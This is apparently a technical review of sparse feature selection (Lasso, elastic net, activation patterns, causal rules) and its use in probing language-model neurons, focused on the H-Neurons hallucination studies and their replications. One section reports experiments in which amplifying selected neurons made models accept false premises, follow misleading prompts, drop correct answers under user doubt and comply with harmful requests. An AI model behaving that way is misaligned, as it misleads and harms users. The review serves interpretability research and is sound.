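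The failure comes from shrinkage. Suppose there is so much data that noise averages out, and let the Lasso minimise half the mean squared error plus λ Σⱼ |βⱼ| with λ = 0.3. If it kept only x₁ and x₂, it would shrink their coefficients from 2 and 3 to 1.7 and 2.7, leaving 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂ unexplained. A feature's coefficient can stay at zero only if the feature's covariance with the unexplained part is at most λ in absolute value. For x₃ this covariance is 0.4, so the Lasso selects x₃ too. The actual coefficients of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1.1, 2.1 and 0.9, and x₃ makes up for some of the shrinkage at a lower total penalty. If the true coefficients of x₁ and x₂ were −2 and 3, the unexplained part would be −0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂, which has zero covariance with x₃, so the Lasso would leave x₃ out.

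No other penalty strength solves the problem. For λ between 0 and ⅔, the coefficients of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2 − 3λ, 3 − 3λ and 3λ, so the coefficient of x₃ reaches zero only when there is no penalty. Under stronger penalties, x₁ drops out before x₃ does. Zhao and Yu found the same problem in a simulation with 1,000 observations, where the Lasso selected x₃ first and never dropped it. More data would not have helped, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

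However, the coefficients approach the correct values of 2, 3 and 0 as λ falls. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) proves more generally that the Lasso's coefficients can converge to the true ones even when the irrepresentable condition fails and the selected set is wrong. A large coefficient is therefore better evidence that a feature is relevant than selection alone. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) recommends discarding features with small coefficients and refitting, or using the adaptive Lasso, which penalises features less if an initial fit gave them large coefficients. Both methods need much weaker conditions than the irrepresentable condition.

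Tuning the penalty λ for prediction also creates false positives. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) explains that the λ that predicts best is smaller than the λ that selects best, so the selected set tends to contain the true features plus some noise features. The review suggests using the Lasso as a filter before a second round of selection. This over-selection may partly explain why the Lasso selected 230 connections in Watanabe and colleagues' simulation, where only 25 were real.

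Zhao and Yu tested how often random correlation matrices satisfy the irrepresentable condition. With 32 features, of which 4 were true, 83.1% of the matrices did. With 256 features, the share was 19.5% when 32 were true and 0% of 1,000 matrices when 64 were. The condition involves regressing each irrelevant feature on the true ones and adding up the coefficients, each multiplied by the sign of that true feature's effect. The absolute value of every total must be below 1. In another simulation, Zhao and Yu checked whether any penalty strength let the Lasso recover 5 true features out of 32. It almost always succeeded when the largest absolute total was well below 0.8 and almost never when it was above 1.3. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) attributes the Lasso's many false positives to how restrictive the condition becomes in high dimensions.

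If the true set has q features, the condition holds whenever all correlations are smaller than 1/(2q − 1) in absolute value, so there is no need to compute the totals in that case. That limit is 0.11 for 5 true features and 0.026 for 20. Larger correlations may still satisfy the condition, depending on their arrangement. But *The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008) points out that it is unclear how to verify the condition without already knowing the true set, so a researcher can hardly check this on real data. Even if the condition holds, it protects only against false positives. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) notes that avoiding false negatives also requires a minimum effect size.

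### Two identical features

The condition fails when a false feature is an exact copy of a true one. Regressing the copy on the original gives a coefficient of 1, so the total is 1 or −1, which is exactly at the limit. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, worked out what each penalty does with such a pair.

If x₁ = x₂, the predictions depend only on the sum β₁ + β₂. Suppose the best sum is 1. The L1 penalty is proportional to |β₁| + |β₂|, which equals 1 for (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), so all three are solutions. Only splits with opposite signs are not solutions, because they have a larger penalty. For example, |β₁| + |β₂| is 2 for (1.5, −0.5). Which solution the researcher sees depends on a detail of the software, such as the order in which it updates the features. The squared penalty is proportional to β₁² + β₂², which has a unique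 minimum at (0.5, 0.5), where it equals 0.5, compared with 1 at (1, 0).

Zou and Hastie proved a limit on how far the elastic net's coefficients can differ for features that are similar but not identical. If two coefficients have the same sign and their features have correlation ρ, the difference is at most a constant times √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, where λ₂ is the strength of the squared penalty. The square root is 0.14 at a correlation of 0.99 and 0.014 at 0.9999. The elastic net therefore tends to keep both features instead of choosing one arbitrarily. This helps if both belong to the true set, but produces a false positive if only one does.

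### Why a correct weight need not mark a source of signal

In these theorems, the true set contains the features that the best linear prediction uses, whether or not they carry the signal. In the two-channel heartbeat example from Haufe and colleagues, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is the independent disturbance. The best weights are (1, −1), so both channels belong to the true set. There are no false features, so the irrepresentable condition holds trivially. A Lasso that selects both channels has recovered the true set, even though x₂ is independent of the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

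A strong L1 penalty can exclude a suppressor, but only by making the prediction less accurate. If s and d both have variance 1 and the Lasso predicts s from the raw channels, it selects only x₁ for λ between ⅓ and 1, and x₁ alone can explain at most half the variance of s. Below λ = ⅓ the Lasso also selects the suppressor, and the prediction becomes perfect as λ approaches 0. A researcher who chooses λ by accuracy will therefore tend to include suppressors that improve the prediction.

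A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the channel that carries the signal. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have different averages on channel 1 but the same average on channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone correlates with the class label at 0.83 and channel 2 alone at 0.04. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, and its output correlates with the label at 0.92.

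*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppressors as a form of collider bias, an association that appears between two independent causes once their common effect is known. Channel 1 is a common effect of s and d. Among observations with the same x₁, a high d implies a low s, so d becomes informative about s. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the problem extends beyond linear weights to common methods for explaining machine-learning models. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that researchers who use such methods to find causes will systematically get false positives and propose interventions that cannot work.

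### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues derive their correction by reversing the classifier. A classifier with weights w computes an output ŝ = wᵀx from the features x. The reverse model writes the features in terms of the output,

x = aŝ + ε,

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. The vector a is the activation pattern. Take all variables to have mean zero, multiply both sides by ŝ and average over observations. The remainder drops out, which leaves E[xŝ] = a Var(ŝ). Because ŝ = xᵀw, the left side is E[xxᵀ]w = Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Hence

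a = Σw / Var(ŝ).

If the signal and the disturbance in the two-channel example have variances v and u, the rows of Σ are (v + u, u) and (u, u). Multiplying Σ by w = (1, −1) gives (v, 0), and dividing by Var(ŝ) = v gives the pattern (1, 0).

The correction also gives identical features the same pattern value, even if the Lasso arbitrarily gave one of them a weight of zero, because they have the same covariance with the output. In Haufe and colleagues' simulations, patterns were much more stable than weights across datasets with different noise structures.

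If the classifier's estimate ŝ still contains noise, the features that carry the noise will appear in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking the classifier's accuracy on new data before interpreting the pattern. If the signal of interest tends to occur with another process, features that reflect only that other process will also have non-zero values in the pattern.

The pattern may also add nothing to a much simpler analysis. For ordinary least squares, w = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, y), so the pattern Σw equals Cov(x, y), the covariance of each feature with the label, which a researcher could compute one feature at a time without fitting a classifier. The equality is not exact for penalised or logistic regression, but in Haufe and colleagues' simulations the plain covariances recovered the true pattern about as well as the corrected weights did.

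A researcher who wants a short list can put the L1 penalty on the pattern instead of the weights, an option Haufe and colleagues offer. With one classifier output, the problem then splits into a separate soft-thresholding for each feature, so keeping one feature no longer causes its duplicate to be dropped. Similarly, Zou and Hastie showed that as the elastic net's squared penalty grows without limit, their rescaled version soft-thresholds each feature's covariance with the outcome and ignores correlations between features. That limit excludes suppressors and keeps duplicates together, but it also loses the noise cancellation that makes a joint classifier accurate.

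The difference between weights and patterns also matters inside neural networks. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that the weights of linear classifiers fitted to image networks' activations can diverge from the direction that represents a concept, because unrelated signals also affect the weights. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how this divergence affects an intervention. For a balanced yes-or-no label, the activation pattern of a least-squares probe is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average activations. The weights point in this direction for every possible concept only if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

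Fel and colleagues trained classifiers to tell land birds from water birds on top of a fixed image model. In the training pictures, the type of background always matched the type of bird, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the background. The researchers penalised the classifier for responding along a "background direction" in the activations and compared ways of estimating that direction. With the direction that best predicted the background, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was only about 61% to 63%. Directions close to the difference of averages gave over 94% in their main experiments. The direction that best predicted the background was therefore a poor guide to what the classifier was using. These directions were dense, but a sparse probe is also fitted to predict, so it could have the same problem.

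### What encoding and decoding models allow one to conclude

Even a perfect pattern describes only associations. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Sebastian Weichwald and colleagues worked out which causal conclusions such associations support. An encoding model predicts the features from the label, and a feature is relevant in encoding if it depends on the label. A decoding model predicts the label from the features, and a feature is relevant in decoding if removing it while keeping all the others makes the best possible prediction worse. In the two-channel example, the disturbance channel is relevant in decoding but not in encoding.

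The conclusions depend on whether the label is a stimulus or a response. A stimulus comes before the brain activity and the experimenter can randomise it, whereas a response comes after the activity.

| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | If the label is a randomised stimulus | If the label is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | Effect of the stimulus | Cause of the response, or shares a cause with it |
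| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes or no | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Cause, or shares a cause |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but gives context for other features | Not a cause, but gives context |
| No | No | Neither effect nor context | Neither cause nor context |

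A sparse classifier is a decoding model, so by itself it supports no causal conclusion about any single feature. Weichwald and colleagues show why with small causal diagrams. If X₂ causes X₁ and X₁ causes the response, X₂ is a cause of the response but adds nothing to decoding once X₁ is included. X₁ may also predict the response only because both have a hidden common cause. Encoding analysis cannot rule this out either, which is why many entries in the last column are inconclusive.

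Combining the encoding and decoding models can reveal more than either alone. Weichwald and colleagues recorded brain activity while participants rested or planned an arm movement, as instructed. They analysed six sources of activity in 17 people. All six were relevant in encoding, so the instruction affected all of them. Only two, in sensorimotor and visual areas, were relevant in decoding. By the rules, at least one of those two was a direct effect of the instruction, and the other four were indirect effects. But the conclusion about the four relies on not detecting relevance, and decoding accuracy was as low as 53% in one participant. A larger study might find some of the four relevant in decoding.

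An activation pattern can show which features are relevant in encoding, but only if all the variables are jointly Gaussian, because otherwise zero covariance does not imply independence. An L1 penalty does not exactly identify the features that are relevant in decoding. If two features are identical, removing either one leaves the best prediction unchanged, so neither is relevant in decoding, but the Lasso will still select at least one of them if the information they share is useful.

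### How well a network's activations meet the conditions

The theory allows the number of candidates to grow much faster than the number of observations, so a language model's many components are not the main obstacle to applying it. Prompts are also easy to produce, but studies often use few. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), for instance, trained a probe for each concept on 243 positive and 243 neutral examples. It recorded activations at every token of each completion, which gives many more rows, but rows from the same text are not independent observations.

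How many neurons a behaviour depends on, and how strongly, is an open question for each behaviour. If a hundred neurons are involved, as in Arora and colleagues' test of subject–verb agreement, the simple guarantee requires all correlations to be below 0.005. If the behaviour depends on thousands of small contributions, many of them will be too small for the Lasso to detect. The theorems also assume that the outcome is a linear function of the features plus independent noise, but a network computes its response through many non-linear steps, so there may be no true set in the theorems' sense.

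Correlation is a more serious problem, because the residual stream carries the same information through many layers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) fitted probes to five versions of a language model, each fine-tuned to have a different hidden concept. The probes identified the concept about equally well from layers 9, 18 and 27. The probes may have partly detected other traces of each version's training, because the same versions appeared in both the training and test data. Still, a sparse classifier given all three layers would have little basis for choosing between them.

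Many components also respond to the same earlier signal. Suppose 20 neurons contribute positively to refusal, and each correlates at 0.71 with an upstream signal that the request is harmful. If they have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at 0.5. A neuron that plays no part in refusal but also correlates with the signal at 0.71 has a total of 0.95, just below the irrepresentable condition's limit of 1. If its correlation with the signal is instead 0.89, the total is 1.20 and the condition fails. The Lasso may then select this neuron because it measures the shared cause more cleanly. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) warns that even when the condition holds, a margin close to zero makes it hard to select the correct features and estimate their coefficients accurately at the same time.

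The causal rules also assume faithfulness, meaning that every statistical independence in the data reflects the causal structure. Weichwald and colleagues consider violations unlikely in nature, but they can occur in a neural network because its activations are exact functions of earlier activations. Suppose a late neuron directly causes the response, and its activation is a one-to-one function of an early neuron's. Each neuron then makes the other redundant for prediction, so both are irrelevant in decoding, and the rules wrongly conclude that the late neuron is not a direct cause.

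Adding more prompts of the same kind reduces noise but leaves these correlations in place. Prompts designed to vary one property at a time can weaken some of them, and switching components off at random can break others. Random switching also brings the data closer to the random designs for which compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives explicit figures for the number of samples needed.

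## Sparse classifiers fitted to a language model's recorded activations

Researchers have usually fitted sparse classifiers to activations recorded on ordinary prompts, so the correlations between components remain in the data. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to selecting brain connections. It fitted an L1-penalised classifier to the activity of every MLP neuron in a language model and obtained a short list of neurons that predict hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Other groups have since repeated the procedure with different models and questions. Together, these experiments test whether the selected neurons predict hallucinations, whether other neurons would do equally well, and whether changing the selected neurons changes the model's answers.

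### Earlier sparse probes

Sparse probes, classifiers that use only a few of a network's activations, predate this work. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) describes how to rank a network's neurons by the weights of an elastic-net classifier trained to predict a property from their activations. The method uses the elastic net because some properties might depend on single specialised neurons and others on groups of correlated neurons.

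*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) identifies a flaw in the ranking step, which gave every label the same number of neurons at each stage. If ten neurons matter for label A and two for label B, the first ten in the ranking include five for each label, so three neurons that do not matter rank above five that do. The paper instead ranks neurons by their average absolute weight across labels. A poor ranking rule can therefore select the wrong neurons even when the classifier is sound.

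In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) directly limited each probe to at most k neurons, with k as low as 1. Checking every set of k neurons is infeasible, so they first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then either solved the remaining problem exactly, for small k, or repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest coefficients. They probed for more than 100 properties of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

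Some single neurons predicted a property almost perfectly in the test data but also responded to other things. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines false positives and missed cases, and its maximum is 1). In ordinary text, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section titles. This was not apparent in the test data because few of the negative examples were section titles.

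Gurnee and colleagues also set some of the selected neurons to zero. Zeroing one neuron that responds to French raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, and hardly changed the error on other text. A neuron can therefore identify French without greatly affecting how well the model predicts it. They warn that probing gives limited insight into causation and that a sparse probe may miss important neurons if they are redundant in the data.

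### How the hallucination study selects neurons

Gao and colleagues drew questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset with short answers. They sampled ten answers to each question from the model and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They excluded questions that it declined to answer and questions that it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes wrongly, the latter to avoid selecting neurons that reflect random variation between samples. GPT-4o then marked the words that state the answer, so that phrases such as "The answer is" would not dilute the signal.

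The classifier's features are contribution scores, not raw activations. Let zⱼₜ be the activation of neuron j at token t, and let wⱼ be the vector that the neuron adds to its layer's output for each unit of activation. The MLP's output is the sum over its neurons, hₜ = Σⱼ zⱼₜwⱼ. The contribution score, known as CETT, is

cⱼₜ = ‖zⱼₜwⱼ‖ / ‖hₜ‖ = |zⱼₜ| ‖wⱼ‖ / ‖hₜ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A neuron with a high activation still gets a low score if its output vector is short. The score also ignores direction. Suppose a layer has only two active neurons, and one adds 3 units along some direction while the other subtracts 2. The output has length 1, so the neurons score 3 and 2, although they work against each other. Gao and colleagues describe CETT as a measure of causal efficacy, but it measures only how much a neuron adds to its layer's output. The effect on the answer depends on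 what later layers do with that output.

The researchers averaged each neuron's score over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens of the response, so each response gives the classifier two rows. A row's label is 1 if it comes from the answer tokens of a false answer, and 0 otherwise. (The paper's formula swaps the labels of true and false answers, but the intended labels are clear from the text.) The full set of 2,000 responses gives 1,000 positive rows and 3,000 negative ones.

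The negative rows are meant to exclude neurons that are active for any factual claim or for text in general, but they may not fully exclude the first kind. A neuron that is equally active for true and false answers, but inactive elsewhere, still separates the 1,000 positive rows from the 2,000 rows of non-answer tokens. The classifier can therefore give it a positive weight and use other neurons to tell true answers from false ones.

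Gao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to these rows and kept the neurons with positive weights, which they call H-Neurons, though elsewhere they define H-Neurons as all neurons with non-zero weights. Contribution scores are never negative, so a positive weight means that a higher score raises the predicted probability of a hallucination if the other scores stay the same. But a neuron can also get a positive weight because its score helps cancel noise, as in Haufe and colleagues' heartbeat example, so a positive weight does not prove that the neuron contributes more to false answers than to true ones.

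Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength in a way that is unusual in brain decoding. They maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the language model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed, to avoid selecting neurons that the model needs for other purposes. Because the selection used the result of an intervention, it was not purely predictive, and the model's TriviaQA performance under suppression is not independent evidence about what the neurons do.

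### How well the selected neurons predict

Gao and colleagues trained the classifiers on TriviaQA and tested them on new TriviaQA questions, general questions from NQ-Open, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions about invented entities, such as a nonexistent medicine. Any confident answer to a question about an invented entity is a hallucination. The test was harder than the training task because it used one sampled answer per question and so included questions that the model answered inconsistently. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same number of random neurons.

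| Model | Selected neurons per 1,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
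| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

Classifiers using the selected neurons were more accurate than those using random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons, by 14 to 20 percentage points on TriviaQA and by 7 to 17 on BioASQ. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where accuracy was 43.1% with the selected neurons and 50.6% with random ones. The classifiers using selected neurons also predicted hallucinations better than chance in the models' base versions, which had not been instruction-tuned.

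Random neurons are a weak baseline because most of a network's neurons probably have little to do with any given question. A small random set still predicted hallucinations on TriviaQA with 56% to 68% accuracy. Adkinson and colleagues used a harder test for brain connections, training models on the connections that feature selection had discarded. The equivalent test here would compare the H-Neurons with the next-best neurons.

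In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. Each model has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, or 348,160 features. They trained a separate classifier for each dataset, fixed the penalty strength in advance and kept every neuron with a non-zero weight. They report AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

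| Dataset | Gemma: neurons | Gemma: AUROC | MedGemma: neurons | MedGemma: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 4 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 7 | 0.955 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 2 | 0.612 |

The classifiers again predicted better than chance with far fewer neurons. Gao and colleagues kept 0.10 per 1,000 neurons, or about 35 in Gemma, while these classifiers kept 9 for the same dataset. The number of "hallucination neurons" in a model therefore depends on the penalty, the training data and the rule for keeping neurons.

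Cavus and colleagues conclude that their detection results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare different measures. Their figure is the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5 (0.311 on TriviaQA), while the original figure is the difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons (0.149). Comparing the accuracies of classifiers trained only on TriviaQA is fairer. For Gemma, the original accuracies were 76.9% on TriviaQA, 70.7% on NQ-Open and 71.0% on BioASQ. The replication's accuracies, averaged over the two classes, were 71.2%, 65.3% and 78.1%, so it did better only on BioASQ.

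The two studies also label hallucinations differently. Gao and colleagues excluded refusals, whereas Cavus and colleagues count an explicit refusal as an incorrect answer, so a question that the model declined ten times is labelled a hallucination. Some of the accuracy of Cavus and colleagues' classifiers may therefore come from recognising refusals.

Classifiers predict hallucinations less well on kinds of task they were not trained on. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general knowledge, legal cases, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgements and security flaws in code. It used a similar contribution score but did not divide by the length of the layer's output. The average AUROC was 0.783 when training and test questions came from the same domain and 0.563 when they did not. Classifiers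 trained on general knowledge questions from TriviaQA scored only 0.51 to 0.63 in the other five domains.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different neurons are involved in hallucinations in different domains, but task format is another possible explanation. TriviaQA asks for free-form answers, while the other five datasets ask the model to choose from two to five options, and any wrong choice counts as a hallucination. If a model chooses one option too often, a classifier can predict errors by recognising that option, which doesn't help it predict errors in a task with other options. This could also explain why some transfers were much worse than chance. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. BioASQ covers a different subject from TriviaQA but also asks for free-form answers, and the original classifiers worked well on it.

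Sparse classifiers can also use attention heads to detect hallucinations. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of later tokens' attention although they carry little meaning, often including the marker at the start of a text. For each head, they calculated the average attention each token receives from later tokens and used the highest few values as features. An L1 penalty kept 1% to 4% of these features, from 38 of 6,720 in one case to 510 of 12,800 in another, and the resulting classifiers were about as accurate as those without the penalty. Each head supplies several features, so the penalty selects individual values rather than whole heads. Binkowski and colleagues describe the signal as correlational and leave it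 to future work to test whether changing the heads would reduce hallucinations.

### Whether other neurons carry the same information

Cavus and colleagues proposed diagnostics for claims that a behaviour is localised in particular neurons. Three of them use one dataset at a time. First, the researchers counted how many selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Second, they repeated the selection on five bootstrap resamples (random samples of the training data drawn with replacement) and used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap. Third, they fitted a dense classifier with a squared penalty, took as many of its top-ranked neurons as the sparse classifier had selected, and counted how many neurons the two sets shared.

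| Dataset (Gemma) | Selected neurons | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Jaccard index between resamples | Share also in the dense classifier's top set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The TriviaQA results come from a separate run of the procedure, which selected 10 neurons instead of 9.

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a highly correlated partner outside the selected set. If ten neurons were truly relevant, the simple guarantee that the Lasso will find them would require all correlations to be below about 0.05. Still, two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, and the shared half may not be the part that predicts hallucinations. Replacing each selected neuron with its partner and refitting the classifier would show whether the partner predicts hallucinations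 as well. Counting how many of the other 348,000 neurons have such partners would show whether high correlation is common across the network or particular to the selected neurons.

The Jaccard index of 0.47 under resampling means that two sets of ten neurons share six or seven, so the list depends partly on the particular questions. Some change is expected, because a bootstrap resample contains only about 63% of the distinct original examples. But Vaddi and Vaddi found a similar average of 0.467 when they retrained each classifier with five random seeds. They call this moderate agreement and take it as evidence of a genuine signal, which is reasonable because random sets of a few neurons from hundreds of thousands would almost never overlap. Still, no single list is definitive, since a second run would replace a substantial part of it.

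The low overlap with the dense classifier is harder to interpret. The dense classifier's squared penalty splits weight among near-duplicate features, so the two rankings should disagree when features are correlated. The disagreement therefore does not show which ranking is better.

Cavus and colleagues also compared the neurons selected from different datasets. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open sets shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open sets shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three. Gemma's TriviaQA set also shared three neurons with MedGemma's BioASQ set. One of these, neuron 4,146 in layer 16, was in Gemma's BioASQ set as well.

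These overlaps are far larger than chance would produce, since random sets of ten and eight neurons would share 0.0002 neurons on average. But chance is a weak baseline, because the L1 penalty tends to select features with large variances unless the researcher rescales them first. The same few neurons might therefore recur even with labels unrelated to hallucination. Fitting the classifier to shuffled labels would test this.

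Applying each classifier to the other datasets gives the clearest evidence against unique localisation. The NQ-Open classifier, trained without any biomedical questions, had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the sets selected from the two datasets shared no neurons. The overlap and the AUROC may come from different runs, which can select different neurons, but they suggest that at least two separate sets of neurons can predict false biomedical answers. The classifier trained on BioASQ predicted them better, with an AUROC of 0.969, but reached only 0.626 on TriviaQA and 0.646 on NQ-Open.

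Cavus and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons are a sparse sample of a larger correlated structure that carries information about hallucinations. This agrees with what Adkinson and colleagues found for brain connections. Nine neurons may be enough to predict false answers even if hundreds carry the information, so the number of neurons a classifier selects does not measure how many carry it.

### What changes when researchers suppress or amplify the neurons

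Gao and colleagues tested the causal role of H-Neurons by multiplying their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while a model generated its answer. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them unchanged, and higher values amplify them. Gao and colleagues suspected that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply with the user, and that hallucination is only one result of this tendency. They therefore measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user expressed doubt, or complied with a harmful request.

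Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests, and rose faster in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. The increase was not always steady; in Gemma-3-4B, for example, the tendency to abandon correct answers first rose and then fell. These tests differ from the task used to select the neurons, so they are better evidence of a causal effect than performance on TriviaQA would be.

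It is less clear that the effect is specific to H-Neurons. The main results do not include random neurons scaled by the same factors, so they do not show how much any disturbance of this size would change compliance. Lower compliance may also reflect damage to the model. For instance, the misleading-information test counts an answer as compliant if it agrees with a passage in the prompt, so a model that had become worse at reading would also seem less compliant.

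Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, compared H-Neurons with their own method of controlling a model's behaviour and found that intervening on H-Neurons did substantial damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the intervention reduced the hallucination rate on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 17.75% to 0.25%, but the model's average score on tests of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge fell by 17.42 percentage points. These figures are for the setting with the lowest hallucination rate, where the neurons clearly affected much more than hallucination. A milder intervention might do less harm.

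Cavus and colleagues included random neurons, chosen from the same layers in the same numbers. The table shows the share of 500 test questions that each model answered correctly, averaged over five random seeds.

| Model and dataset | No change | Selected neurons suppressed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

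Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppressing the selected neurons has a significant effect which random neurons do not reproduce, but their figures do not support the second part. In Gemma, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points with the selected neurons and by 1.4 points with random ones, so random neurons reproduced more than half of the effect. The remaining difference of 1 point is five questions out of 500. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing the selected ones lowered it (0.9 points). The claim requires a test of selected against random neurons, but the reported tests (p < 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma) compare suppression only with the unchanged model.

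The direction of the effect is also unexpected, since suppressing the selected neurons made the model less accurate. If those neurons caused false answers, accuracy should have risen. One possible reason is that suppression made the model decline more questions, and refusals count as incorrect. This would fit the idea that the neurons promote compliance. Another possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues kept all neurons with non-zero weights, so their sets could include neurons with negative weights, which indicate correct answers.

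Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the selected neurons in three models, using 200 new questions from each of their six domains, and found no statistically significant effect on hallucination. Within a domain, switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06. They conclude that H-Neurons are useful signs of hallucination but not sufficient to control it. They also note that Gao and colleagues measured compliance, not factual accuracy, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

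A more careful selection procedure also left the causal question open. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied invented references in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 1.77 million MLP neurons. They used the same contribution score and looked separately for neurons that predict errors in the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (the publication's permanent identifier). They fitted an elastic net to 20 random halves of the data, instead of relying on one L1 fit, and kept neurons that had positive weights and were selected in more than 60% of the fits. No neuron passed this threshold when they shuffled the labels.

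This protects against accidental selections, but it can also exclude relevant neurons. If about half of the fits select one of two near-duplicate neurons and the rest select the other, neither passes the 60% threshold. The elastic net's squared penalty reduces this risk, but here most of the penalty was L1.

Chen and colleagues then compared the model's accuracy when they set the selected neurons to zero and when they set equal numbers of random neurons to zero. The table gives the percentage of references in which the field was correct.

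| Field | Selected neurons | No change | Selected neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Suppressing the selected neurons raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points for both titles and authors, barely changed it for DOIs, and lowered it for years and venues. Each test asked for about 100 references, so a gain of 6 points is only six or seven references. Accuracy was higher with the selected neurons suppressed than with random ones suppressed in four of the five fields (p = 0.062). With only five fields, the lowest p-value this test could have given was 0.031, if all five had favoured the selected neurons. The comparison is also biased towards the selected neurons, because suppressing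 random ones lowered accuracy so much, by 16 points for titles.

Amplifying the neurons had larger effects but was less specific. When Chen and colleagues multiplied the activations of the title neurons by four, title accuracy fell from 76.3% to 4.7%. But author accuracy also fell to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, so the intervention disrupted the whole reference. They used random neurons only in the suppression test, so it is unclear whether amplifying any 224 neurons fourfold would have had the same effect.

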